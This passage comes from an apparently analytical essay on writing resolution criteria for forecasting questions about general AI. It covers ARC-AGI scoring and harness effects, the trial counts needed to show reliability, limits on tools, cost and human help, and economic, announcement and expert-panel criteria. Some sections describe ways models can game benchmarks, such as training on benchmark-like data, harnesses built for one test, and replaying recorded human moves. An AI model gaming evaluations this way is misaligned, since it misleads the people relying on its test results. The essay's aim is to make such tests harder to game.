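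Ng argues that when a test set is fixed in advance, developers tune their models to it, at least indirectly, and that any such set covers only a small part of intelligence. Letting judges choose the work freely avoids both problems, but only if they make several choices. If a single judge picked a call center, a system that can only answer calls would pass. A forecasting question could require ten jobs picked at random from the occupations on a national list that can be done at a computer. This would cost far more than looking up a benchmark score, because each job would take several days and need professionals for comparison.

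On the Dwarkesh Podcast, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said that no single test could show that a system has reached human level. Legg would want a comprehensive suite of tests, followed by an "adversarial approach" in which people look for things that people can do and the machine can't.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes a more specific version, "minimal AGI", which is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. A system qualifies if it passes the tests for all of these tasks and if teams with access to every detail of the system then search for months without finding a weak point.

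A bundle would do very badly in such a search, because the teams could read the list of specialists and set tasks that fall between them. But the developer would have to let the teams inspect its system, and people writing a forecasting question can't compel that. With ordinary customer access, the teams would search more slowly but could still succeed.

The criteria would also have to say what counts as a weak point. Months of searching will turn up something odd in any system, just as psychologists have found visual illusions that fool nearly everyone. One workable rule would count a kind of task only if most adults can do it and the system keeps failing newly written examples of it. The teams should also earn money for every weak point they confirm, because an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of generality if nobody tried hard.

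### Tasks that cross domains

Suppose a system has to play chess against a nine-year-old, lose narrowly, and then explain which of the child's moves was best. A strong chess program would win in 20 moves, and a chat program might lose track of the board. The task requires both chess skill and conversation, and the system has to use what it knows about the child to decide how to play. A system that only routes the request to one specialist fails. A general model directing the chess program might succeed, but that system would be more than a collection of separate specialists.

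Testers can measure how well a system combines its abilities by giving it the parts of a task separately and then together. Suppose it identifies the fault in a repair video 95% of the time, and writes correct instructions for a fault described in text 95% of the time. If nothing is lost between the two steps, and failures in one are unrelated to failures in the other, it should manage the whole task about

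0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%

of the time. A result of 60% would show that it combines the two badly. That wouldn't prove that it has separate components, since a single network can also be bad at combining what it knows.

These tasks are harder to grade, because one piece of work can be good in one respect and bad in another. They also need to stay secret, because once developers know that a test requires turning repair videos into written instructions, they can build a pipeline for that task.

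### Learning during the test: ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are based on Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use visual puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 uses small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the standard. The score for each completed level is

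(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. This makes it very costly to try everything until something works.

In early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that researchers had built by hand for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. A bundle would fail in the same way. The harness contained a good strategy for the first game, but neither the harness nor the model could work out a strategy for the new game.

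General models then improved quickly. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 about three months earlier. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, and in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

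The ARC Prize Foundation published its 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a special adapter from its provider. In the foundation's separate competition, whose winning programs are open source and run offline, the best entry scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

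The leading models can evidently learn unfamiliar puzzle games about as efficiently as a good human beginner. It is less certain that they learn everything else that well, because the genre is no longer new. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game with an unusual mix of rules. A question about learning should therefore include different kinds of tasks, such as learning a board game, an invented language and an office procedure.

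The system may also have to remember what it learned. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning problems and only 30% on similar ones a day later. Testing the model in a single session would miss this drop. Reynolds proposes teaching a system new material and testing it in later sessions, without external support. A test of work like Ng's could include teaching a procedure on Monday and asking the system to use it on Thursday, with or without notes.

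### Putting a number on "reliably"

Both Metaculus questions require a system to pass a Turing test "reliably", without giving a number. A usable definition needs a success rate and a number of trials.

Suppose a system truly succeeds 95% of the time and its trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the chance of another. It will succeed in 59 trials out of 59 with probability

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

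A system with a 95% success rate has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 independent trials in a row, and a weaker system has a smaller chance. So 59 successes without a failure rule out a success rate below 95% at the 5% level. With 58 trials, the chance is 5.1%, which is just too high. Testing for a different success rate requires a very different number of trials.

| Success rate to establish | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
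|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A perfect record is a harsh requirement. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing 59 trials in a row. If the test instead has 93 trials and allows one failure, that system's chance of passing rises to 76%, and the test is just as hard for weak systems.

The criteria should also limit repeated attempts. A system with a true success rate of 95% has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-trial test in one attempt, but if its developer can run the test 20 times and report the best result, the chance rises to about 63%. The trials also have to differ enough to count as independent, because a system that can solve one puzzle will probably solve 58 slight variations of it too.

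"Reliably" needs another definition in a Turing test, where even a perfect imitation wins only half of its games on average. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if interrogators aren't significantly better than chance at finding the human. That rule alone would make small tests easier to pass. If interrogators are right in eight games out of ten, the result isn't quite significant, because they would do at least that well 5.5% of the time by guessing. To guard against this, Jones and Bergen ran more than 100 games for each persona model in each of the first two studies, and included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak program.

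A forecasting question can avoid the problem by requiring a minimum win rate over a minimum number of games, such as 45% of 400. Over 400 games, a perfect imitation's win rate has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so it would fall below 45% only about 2% of the time.

### Passing every category or passing on average

If a criterion sets only an average score, as the exam criterion in question 5121 does, a system can pass despite scoring zero in one category. A system that scores zero on long-term memory can't learn a job, however high its other scores are. Reynolds makes a similar objection to the equal weights in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, and suggests giving central abilities more weight. In one illustration, reasoning counts for 14% and processing speed for 6%. But even with unequal weights, high scores in other categories can make up for a zero.

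Requiring a pass in every category prevents this, but then chance matters more. Suppose the bar is 90% in each of ten categories, each category has 100 questions, and the system's true accuracy is 92% everywhere. It has about an 82% chance of clearing the bar in any one category, so its chance of clearing all ten is only

0.82¹⁰ ≈ 14%

although it is good enough in every one of them.

It is better to require a high average and a lower minimum in every subject, like the 75% minimum that question 5121 used to have. In the ten-category example, a system with a true accuracy of 92% would almost never score below 75 out of 100 by bad luck, but a bundle with no component for one of the subjects would always fail that subject unless it could pass by guessing.

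## Setting the conditions of the test

A product can pass well-chosen tasks without any AI if people do the work. Amazon Mechanical Turk works this way, and Morris and colleagues use it as their example of "General Non-AI." The question therefore has to forbid people from doing the tasks, which is a condition on how the system works.

No criterion for general AI is purely behavioural. A program that tries every possible answer will eventually pass any test that allows unlimited guesses, so a test has to limit attempts, and even that limit restricts how a system can reach its answers. A question writer has to choose which conditions to impose, and should know which systems each one wrongly excludes and whether anyone can check that it was met.

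### People inside the system

People contribute to every AI system by writing the text it learns from and grading its answers, so a ban on human help should start when the system receives its first task. Such a ban doesn't cover help recorded before the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report on a set of puzzle games, describes a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people made earlier. Nobody helps this program during the test, so it can be excluded only by using new tasks.

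The criteria can let the system talk to people who are part of the task, such as a client, and forbid anyone else to contribute. A ban on all human involvement would exclude too much. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help among the abilities a general system needs. An AI accountant that asks a client for a missing receipt, for example, is doing the job properly.

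For short tasks, the tester can rule out human help with a time limit. At 40 words a minute, a person needs 15 minutes to type a 600-word answer, so a limit of one minute rules out a hidden typist. Sending 2,000 tasks at once also helps, but a company that gave people only the hardest 1% would need only 20 workers, so every answer needs its own time limit. Neither method works for jobs that last several days, like those in Ng's test, because somebody could correct the work overnight. For those jobs, the tester has to run the system on an isolated machine or accept the developer's word that nobody helped.

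### Tools and internet access

A ban on internet access prevents a system from looking up answers, hiring other companies' services or contacting people. It also prevents the system from working the way most office workers do, since few employers would expect an accountant to work from memory.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has a policy of testing without extra tools by default, and testers must declare any exception. It bans web search because a search could leak the secret tasks. The people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 had no code interpreter or scratch pad either, so ARC Prize treats results from a harness with a code sandbox as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

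However, the testers control only their own side of the connection. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a commercial model may use its own tools behind its "blackbox" API (the interface through which other programs call it). ARC Prize's separate competition solves this by running every program offline, which excludes GPT, Claude and every other system available only through an API. Most forecasters have these systems in mind when they think about general AI.

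A question about useful work should usually allow tools, such as a browser and a code sandbox, and have the tester supply them. The tester can then log everything the system does with these tools and give the same ones to the people in the comparison. The log won't cover anything the company has connected on its own servers, but a hidden search engine is much less useful when the tasks are new.

### Attempts, time and cost

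A limit on attempts prevents a system from guessing until it is right. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a program submits two answers for each test puzzle and gets the point if either is correct. Some puzzles are ambiguous, and the human participants also had two attempts. But the limit applies only to submitted answers. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that generates up to 29 candidate solutions using text, images and code. Three AI judges then read all the reasoning and choose the two answers to submit.

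Strict limits are also a poor fit for some work. Programmers normally run their code many times before handing it over, and a system that did the same would fail a test that allowed only one run. ARC-AGI-3 instead counts the moves a player makes and stops the system at five times the human median. Because the scoring squares the ratio of human moves to AI moves, a system that needed that many moves to finish a level would score only about 4% on it anyway.

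Time limits prevent slow exhaustive searches only if the criteria also limit cost. ARC Prize, for example, gives outside submissions 12 hours, in which 1,000 rented machines can do 12,000 hours of computing. A tight limit would also exclude systems that are slow but useful, and Burnell and colleagues point out that speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Allowing as much time as a skilled person needs would avoid most of these exclusions, but a person secretly doing the work could also meet that limit.

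A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model shows why cost matters. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), it scored 76% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. A question with a threshold of 85% and no cost limit would have resolved yes because of the $20,000 run, even though hardly any customer would pay that much.

A cost limit excludes abilities that are real but expensive, though perhaps not for long. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that by early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% on the same benchmark for $1.88 per puzzle. The price of a high score had fallen by a factor of about 10,000 in just over a year. If other prices fall anywhere near as fast, a cost limit will delay a question's resolution by a year or two.

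The resolver can read the cost from the bill. ARC Prize uses public retail prices, which outsiders can check, although a company could sell its product at a loss to meet a limit. ARC Prize's policy also caps each run at $10,000, or about $83 for each of the 120 hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Yet the 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra that ARC Prize published for ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 cost between $17,332 and $49,791. According to the policy, its selection criteria can change and earlier results may not meet them, which might explain the discrepancy. A forecasting question should set its own limit, because adopting "ARC Prize's rules" would leave the resolver to decide whether those runs count.

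Limiting the AI's spending to what a person would cost can be very strict, even though it sounds fair. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### One version, with no adjustments

A question should require the same version of the system for every task. Otherwise a developer could use a different model for each task, or add a component after seeing where the system fails. A preview may also differ from the released product. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting, well below the preview's score.

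The rule against changing the system during the test should apply only to changes made by the developer, because a ban on all changes would exclude systems that learn by taking notes or updating their own weights. The developer should still be allowed to make repairs, such as restarting a crashed server, if it reports them.

A tester who downloads the model can check that it has not changed during the test by comparing digital fingerprints of its files from before and after, or can prevent changes by keeping the developer away from the machine. If the product is closed, the tester has to trust the developer's version name. Repeating 50 early tasks at the end would reveal a drastic change, but a small improvement would go unnoticed because chance alone can move a score on 50 tasks by several points.

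Adjustments before the test are harder to define, because every developer prepares its product for something. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a workable rule from ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet. He rules out any harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings if the company didn't develop them for the benchmark and offers them to all API users, as long as the settings and cost are reported. Outsiders can check whether a setting is on sale, but they can't easily check why the company developed it.

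For its main leaderboard, ARC Prize also requires commercial APIs to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a product with so many paying customers is under pressure to be good at more than one benchmark. This rule is easy to apply to companies that disclose their revenue, but a forecasting question about the first general AI shouldn't copy it, because it would exclude a better system from a university laboratory.

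### The same model with two harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize planned to publish official scores without a special harness, reasoning that future general AI shouldn't need help made for a particular task. Models still needed some software to connect them to the games, and the details of that software mattered a great deal.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this software had held its model back. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, as it does in its own products. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about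 a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and summarizing long conversations. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and Faisal. ARC Prize's *Results* doesn't label the harness for Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, but that score must come from the adapter, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard harness.

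| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A question that required 85% on ARC-AGI-3 would have resolved yes with the adapter and no with the standard harness. The harness also changes which model leads. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none", far above its best score in the standard harness with reasoning set to the maximum.

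People easily overlook which test setup produced a score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

Scores also differ greatly between harnesses on other tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another, and GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%. The paper cautions that public harnesses differ in many ways, so these results don't show which feature matters. It recommends that researchers disclose the harness or use the same one for every model.

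For most questions about general AI, I would be inclined to choose

 the provider adapter, because any customer can buy those features and companies didn't build them for the benchmark. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions. Whichever one the writer prefers, the criteria have to name it.

### Limits on training data

A limit on training data, such as the old SAT clause in question 3479, is meant to prevent memorization, but outsiders can't check whether a system meets it. Such a limit would also exclude a capable system merely because somebody had posted old exams online. ARC Prize doesn't limit the computing or money used to train the models in outside submissions.

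ARC Prize relies on secrecy instead. It requires companies to agree not to retain the hidden tasks sent to their models, but acknowledges that some may leak over time and plans new versions of the benchmark roughly every year. It also compares scores on public and hidden tasks, and accepts an outside submission only if the two are within 3 percentage points for ARC-AGI-2 or 15 for ARC-AGI-3. This check works only if the testers know which set is harder, and for ARC-AGI-3 that isn't obvious. The technical report from March describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while the current policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set, the hidden games used to test commercial models.

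Familiar material can affect a result even if the hidden tasks stay secret. In 2025, ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles presented as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colors. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's color code. ARC Prize (2025) took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. It concluded that models were probably overfitting to the benchmark because the public and hidden puzzles were so similar, but it couldn't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or how much it helped.

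This isn't evidence that the hidden puzzles leaked, and ARC Prize didn't withdraw the score. It had designed the hidden set to resist overfitting, but then decided that hiding the puzzles was not enough. For ARC-AGI-3, it deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones.

Hiding a benchmark's name doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 without telling them which benchmark it was. According to the paper, a model could still recognize a game from its appearance or rules. Two of the models were released after the games became public, so the paper treats their nearly perfect scores as evidence about the public set only.

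A question writer can replace the limit on training data with a requirement that the tasks be written after the developer has stopped changing the system. The system then can't have trained on those tasks, and a resolver can check the dates without seeing any training data. The rule doesn't prevent training on similar tasks, so the kinds of task should be new as well.

### Who can check each condition

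The way to check a condition depends largely on where the system runs.

| Condition | Closed product | System on the tester's machine |
|---|---|---|
| No person does the work | Setup enforces it for short tasks; otherwise developer's word | Setup enforces it |
| No internet or outside tools | Developer's word | Setup enforces it |
| Number of submitted answers | Tester sees it | Tester sees it |
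| Time | Tester sees it | Tester sees it |
| Cost | Tester sees the price | Tester sees the computing bill |
| Same version throughout | Developer's word | Setup enforces it |
| No adjustment between tasks | Developer's word | Setup enforces it |
| Limits on training data | Audit only | Audit only |

A forecasting question shouldn't include a condition that only an audit could check unless the developer has already agreed to the audit. Otherwise the resolver must guess or let the developer's refusal decide the outcome. Conditions that rest on the developer's word are more acceptable, because a false public statement can damage the company and may be exposed by former employees. The criteria should specify what the developer has to state and how the question resolves if it declines.

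### Limits instead of a ban on joined specialists

Limiting preparation time can largely replace a clause requiring the system to be "unified". Suppose a developer needs two weeks to build a specialist and connect it to the rest of the system. The tester freezes the system, picks 30 kinds of work from a wide list, and allows a day for each. The developer has no time to add anything, so a bundle of specialists fails unless it already covers all 30. A system that builds its own specialist within the day can still pass, as it should.

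Cost limits exclude a different kind of composite system, one that runs many models or many attempts on every task. Land's system scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $38.99 per puzzle, when the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. A harness by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Only Land's system would have met a 60% threshold, and a limit of $10 per puzzle would have excluded it without requiring the resolver to count its models.

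But a cost limit does little against a router, which usually runs only one model per task and, like Lee's table, can be cheaper than the best single model. Some specialists are also extremely cheap. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a puzzle solver without neural networks that costs $0.000035 per puzzle. They combined it with the neural network that had won the previous year's competition and scored 31.53% within the competition's computing limits, better than either part alone.

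Limits on preparation fail when the developer knows the kind of task in advance. The system that won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition worked out the rules of each puzzle from a few examples, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The puzzles were new to the system, but their format had been public since 2025. Its score of 91.25% is good evidence that it can solve such puzzles, but almost no evidence that it could do an accountant's job.

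A bundle of specialist systems covering nearly everything on the list could also pass the test within all these limits. Only the one-model boundary would exclude it, and applying that boundary requires a developer willing to let outsiders verify the design.

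## Resolving without a test: economic effects, announcements and expert verdicts

A question about general AI can also resolve without a test, based on a change in the economy, a company's announcement or the verdict of a panel of experts. The resolver then doesn't have to run any tasks or find out whether a product contains one model or many. But the outcome depends partly on what employers, lawmakers, publicists or panel members decide to do.

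### Economic effects

OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the charter uses the plural "systems", a thousand specialist programs that together outperformed people at most paid work would seem to qualify as well as a single model would. Definitions of "transformative AI" drop the comparison with people. The term usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, so a question writer could ask whether world economic growth will exceed some figure.

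The best argument for economic criteria is that they are hard to game. Training a model on puzzles that resemble a benchmark can raise its score, but a company can't change a country's employment statistics without changing employment. The figures come from statistical offices that have no stake in the answer, and a resolver can look them up in minutes. A collection of specialized AI systems that did most of a country's office work would have shown whatever breadth that work requires.

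An economic criterion resolves late, and the delay depends on much besides AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI becomes able to do 80% of paid work, but the law reserves a fifth of that for licensed people such as doctors and notaries. This leaves 64% of paid work open to AI. If a tenth of the remaining employers switch to AI each year, AI will take 15 years to reach more than half of all paid work. If the law reserved two fifths instead, only 48% would be open, and a question about "most" work would never resolve as yes, even though the AI would be just as capable.

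A question can avoid this delay by asking what AI could do, whether or not employers use it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, mentions a common forecasting threshold, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025. But Aguilera Briones notes that it is hard to settle what AI could automate before it is deployed. Statistical offices count the work that machines already do. Somebody would have to test the AI to find out what else it could do, and the question would then need to specify the tasks and conditions for that test.

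Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks that humans are paid to do could feasibly be automated. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year forecast came due in 2023, but nobody can score it properly because even the 21.5% was a matter of opinion. Answers also differed significantly between conferences.

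The phrase "most economically valuable work" causes another problem because the work it covers changes over time. Two centuries ago, most people in most countries farmed. Machines now do nearly all the heavy farm work in rich countries, but people moved to other jobs, and nobody would say that tractors outperform humans at most valuable work today. Likewise, if AI made accounting almost free, accounting would shrink as a share of the economy, and the jobs still done by people would make up more of it. Fixing the list of jobs at a date such as 2025 solves this, but some of those jobs may no longer exist when the question resolves.

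Economic effects are also an indirect measure of intelligence. Aguilera Briones points out that a system can displace workers because it is cheap, without matching their thinking, and can match people at tasks nobody pays for. This limitation matters when the aim is to learn how intelligent a system is, but not when the aim is to plan unemployment insurance.

Interest rates might give an earlier economic signal. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports the economist Basil Halperin's argument that if investors expected AI to speed up growth, real interest rates (rates minus inflation) would rise well before the growth arrived. Halperin's rule of thumb is that real rates rise one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth, so they would be near 10% if investors expected 10% growth. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and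 Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centers. But they barely moved when GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, and the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly on average around major model releases.

A question about the yield on inflation-protected US government bonds would be easy to resolve because the yield is public. But the yield reflects what investors expect, and government borrowing and central banks also affect it. The question would work better as part of Tetlock's cluster of small questions than as a criterion for general AI.

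### Two wordings, 69 years apart

A survey of AI researchers shows how strongly economic forecasts depend on a single noun in the question. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents gave either probabilities for set years or years for set probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

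One question was about high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about full automation of labor, which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents to both were told to consider what would be feasible, regardless of what employers adopted. The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labor.

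An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, unless an occupation contains something that isn't a task. The occupation milestone should therefore come at most slightly after the task milestone, but the survey forecast for it was 69 years later.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the same gap in an earlier survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. Of those researchers, 352 (21%) responded. They gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 45 years, but put the same chance of full automation of labor at 122 years.

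| Year of survey | Even chance of every task | Even chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The most likely explanation is that the two words bring different things to mind. "Task" suggests something short, such as translating a letter, while "occupation" suggests responsibility for a whole job, including dealing with angry customers. Some people may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Either way, the answer to one question can't simply be substituted for the answer to the other.

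The gap looks larger in years than it would in probabilities. If an averaged curve rises by half a percentage point a year, a 15-point difference between two curves moves the date when the probability reaches 50% by 30 years. Still, changing "task" to "occupation" moved the date far more than the progress between the 2022 and 2023 surveys did. The forecast for every task moved 13 years earlier over that period, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

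Respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027, which is now less than a month away. They had not seen any of the systems of the past two years, so their dates are more useful for comparing question wordings than for predicting AI. A writer who wants to ask about jobs could add that an occupation counts as automatable once machines can do every task in it. Forecasters would then at least be answering the same question, even if they still pictured it differently.

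### Announcements

Announcements are much easier to date. Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, has a contract on whether any company will officially announce that it has achieved AGI. Solflare's June 2026 copy of the listing, *When will any company achieve AGI?*, shows prices that imply a 64% chance before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. The company has to state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Terms such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count. The resolver can rely on the company itself, its filings with the US securities regulator or 19 named news organizations.

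Another Kalshi contract covers OpenAI alone and names OpenAI as the only source. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* reported its April 2026 prices as 15% for AGI before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. Polymarket, a rival exchange, had a contract that would resolve as yes if OpenAI or an official representative announced by the end of 2026 that OpenAI had created AGI. In June, Struct listed 504 traders and a volume of only $78,000 for that contract, so its price probably wasn't very informative.

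These contracts are attractive because the resolver only has to read a statement. Kalshi also works hard on their wording. The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts* describes a library of more than 500 templates, an AI agent that looks for ambiguities, a second employee who reviews each new market, and a bounty for users who find flaws. But strict wording can produce odd outcomes. Kalshi ran a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call, and settled it as no after the executive said "Warner Brothers".

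Statements about AGI are rarely even that clear. For example, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, he also said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model", according to Axios, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." A trader who had bet on yes could argue that Brockman was speaking as the company's official representative at its own event. A trader who had bet on no could reply that a personal belief isn't a corporate announcement, and that a company that leaves the verdict to its users hasn't announced one. Both readings are reasonable, and neither depends on what Astra can do.

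Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI. By Roytburg's count it was at least the third time Huang had declared AGI. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but the September post didn't mention that benchmark. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. The post couldn't satisfy Kalshi's contract, which requires a company to announce its own achievement, but an offhand remark on an Nvidia earnings call might, if taken literally. AInauten's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again* reports that Huang said Nvidia had "achieved AGI" and almost immediately called the milestone "senseless".

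The probability of an announcement combines the probability of AGI with guesses about how companies behave:

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Suppose one trader gives AGI a 40% chance by the deadline, and expects an announcement with probability 80% if it arrives and 30% if it doesn't. The trader's overall chance of an announcement is then 0.32 + 0.18 = 50%. Another trader gives AGI only a 20% chance, but expects an announcement with probability 90% if it arrives and 40% if it doesn't, which gives 0.18 + 0.32 = 50%. Both would price a $1 contract on the announcement at 50 cents, although the first thinks AGI is twice as likely as the second does.

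Market prices suggest that forecasts of AGI announcements partly reflect expected corporate behavior. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year at 11% to 15%, while Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to arise before or after 2036. At a constant yearly rate, a 50% chance over about ten years is roughly 7% a year for all companies combined. The comparison is rough because the sites have different traders and Manifold uses play money. But it is consistent with traders in the announcement markets allowing for a claim of AGI that most experts would reject.

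An announcement question can also resolve No when general AI exists. A company might build it and avoid the word, because its lawyers advise against it or because it prefers to talk about "superintelligence". An announcement question suits someone who will be affected by the announcement, such as an investor or a party to a contract that mentions AGI. For others, it is mainly an easier substitute for asking whether general AI has been built.

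### Expert verdicts

A panel of experts can reject an announcement that is plainly marketing. It can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when the question opened, and its members can sign confidentiality agreements to examine a system the public can't see. Metaculus relies on small committees of this kind when people dispute its two questions.

Experts disagree about general AI even when they have seen the same results. Early in 2026, Chen and colleagues concluded that language models had already reached human-level intelligence. In September, after testing the much stronger Astra, one group said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age. In the same article, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said there will probably never be a single test.

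When a field is divided, the verdict depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 40% of the qualified experts would say yes. A panel of three chosen at random would have a majority for yes about 35% of the time, and a panel of nine about 27% of the time. It would take around 65 members to bring that chance down to 5%. Adding members hardly helps if the person choosing them knows the experts' views.

A panel can have a conflict of interest when a lot of money depends on its verdict, as the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows. In 2019 OpenAI made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Aguilera Briones, public reports indicate that OpenAI itself would make the initial decision about whether it had, so OpenAI stood to gain from its own verdict.

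The charter's definition was too vague to settle a dispute between two companies. Willison cites a December 2024 report in The Information that under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the maximum due to its earliest investors. An auditor can confirm that a company has made $100 billion, but people could still disagree about whether its systems are "able to generate" that much. Large sums are also weak evidence of generality, since Nvidia took in $96 billion of revenue in a single quarter of 2026 by selling chips.

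In October 2025 the companies added a panel. Microsoft (2025) announced that once OpenAI declared AGI, independent experts would verify the declaration. Several things depended on the verdict:

- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
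- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, though it would keep rights to models and products through 2032 in any case.

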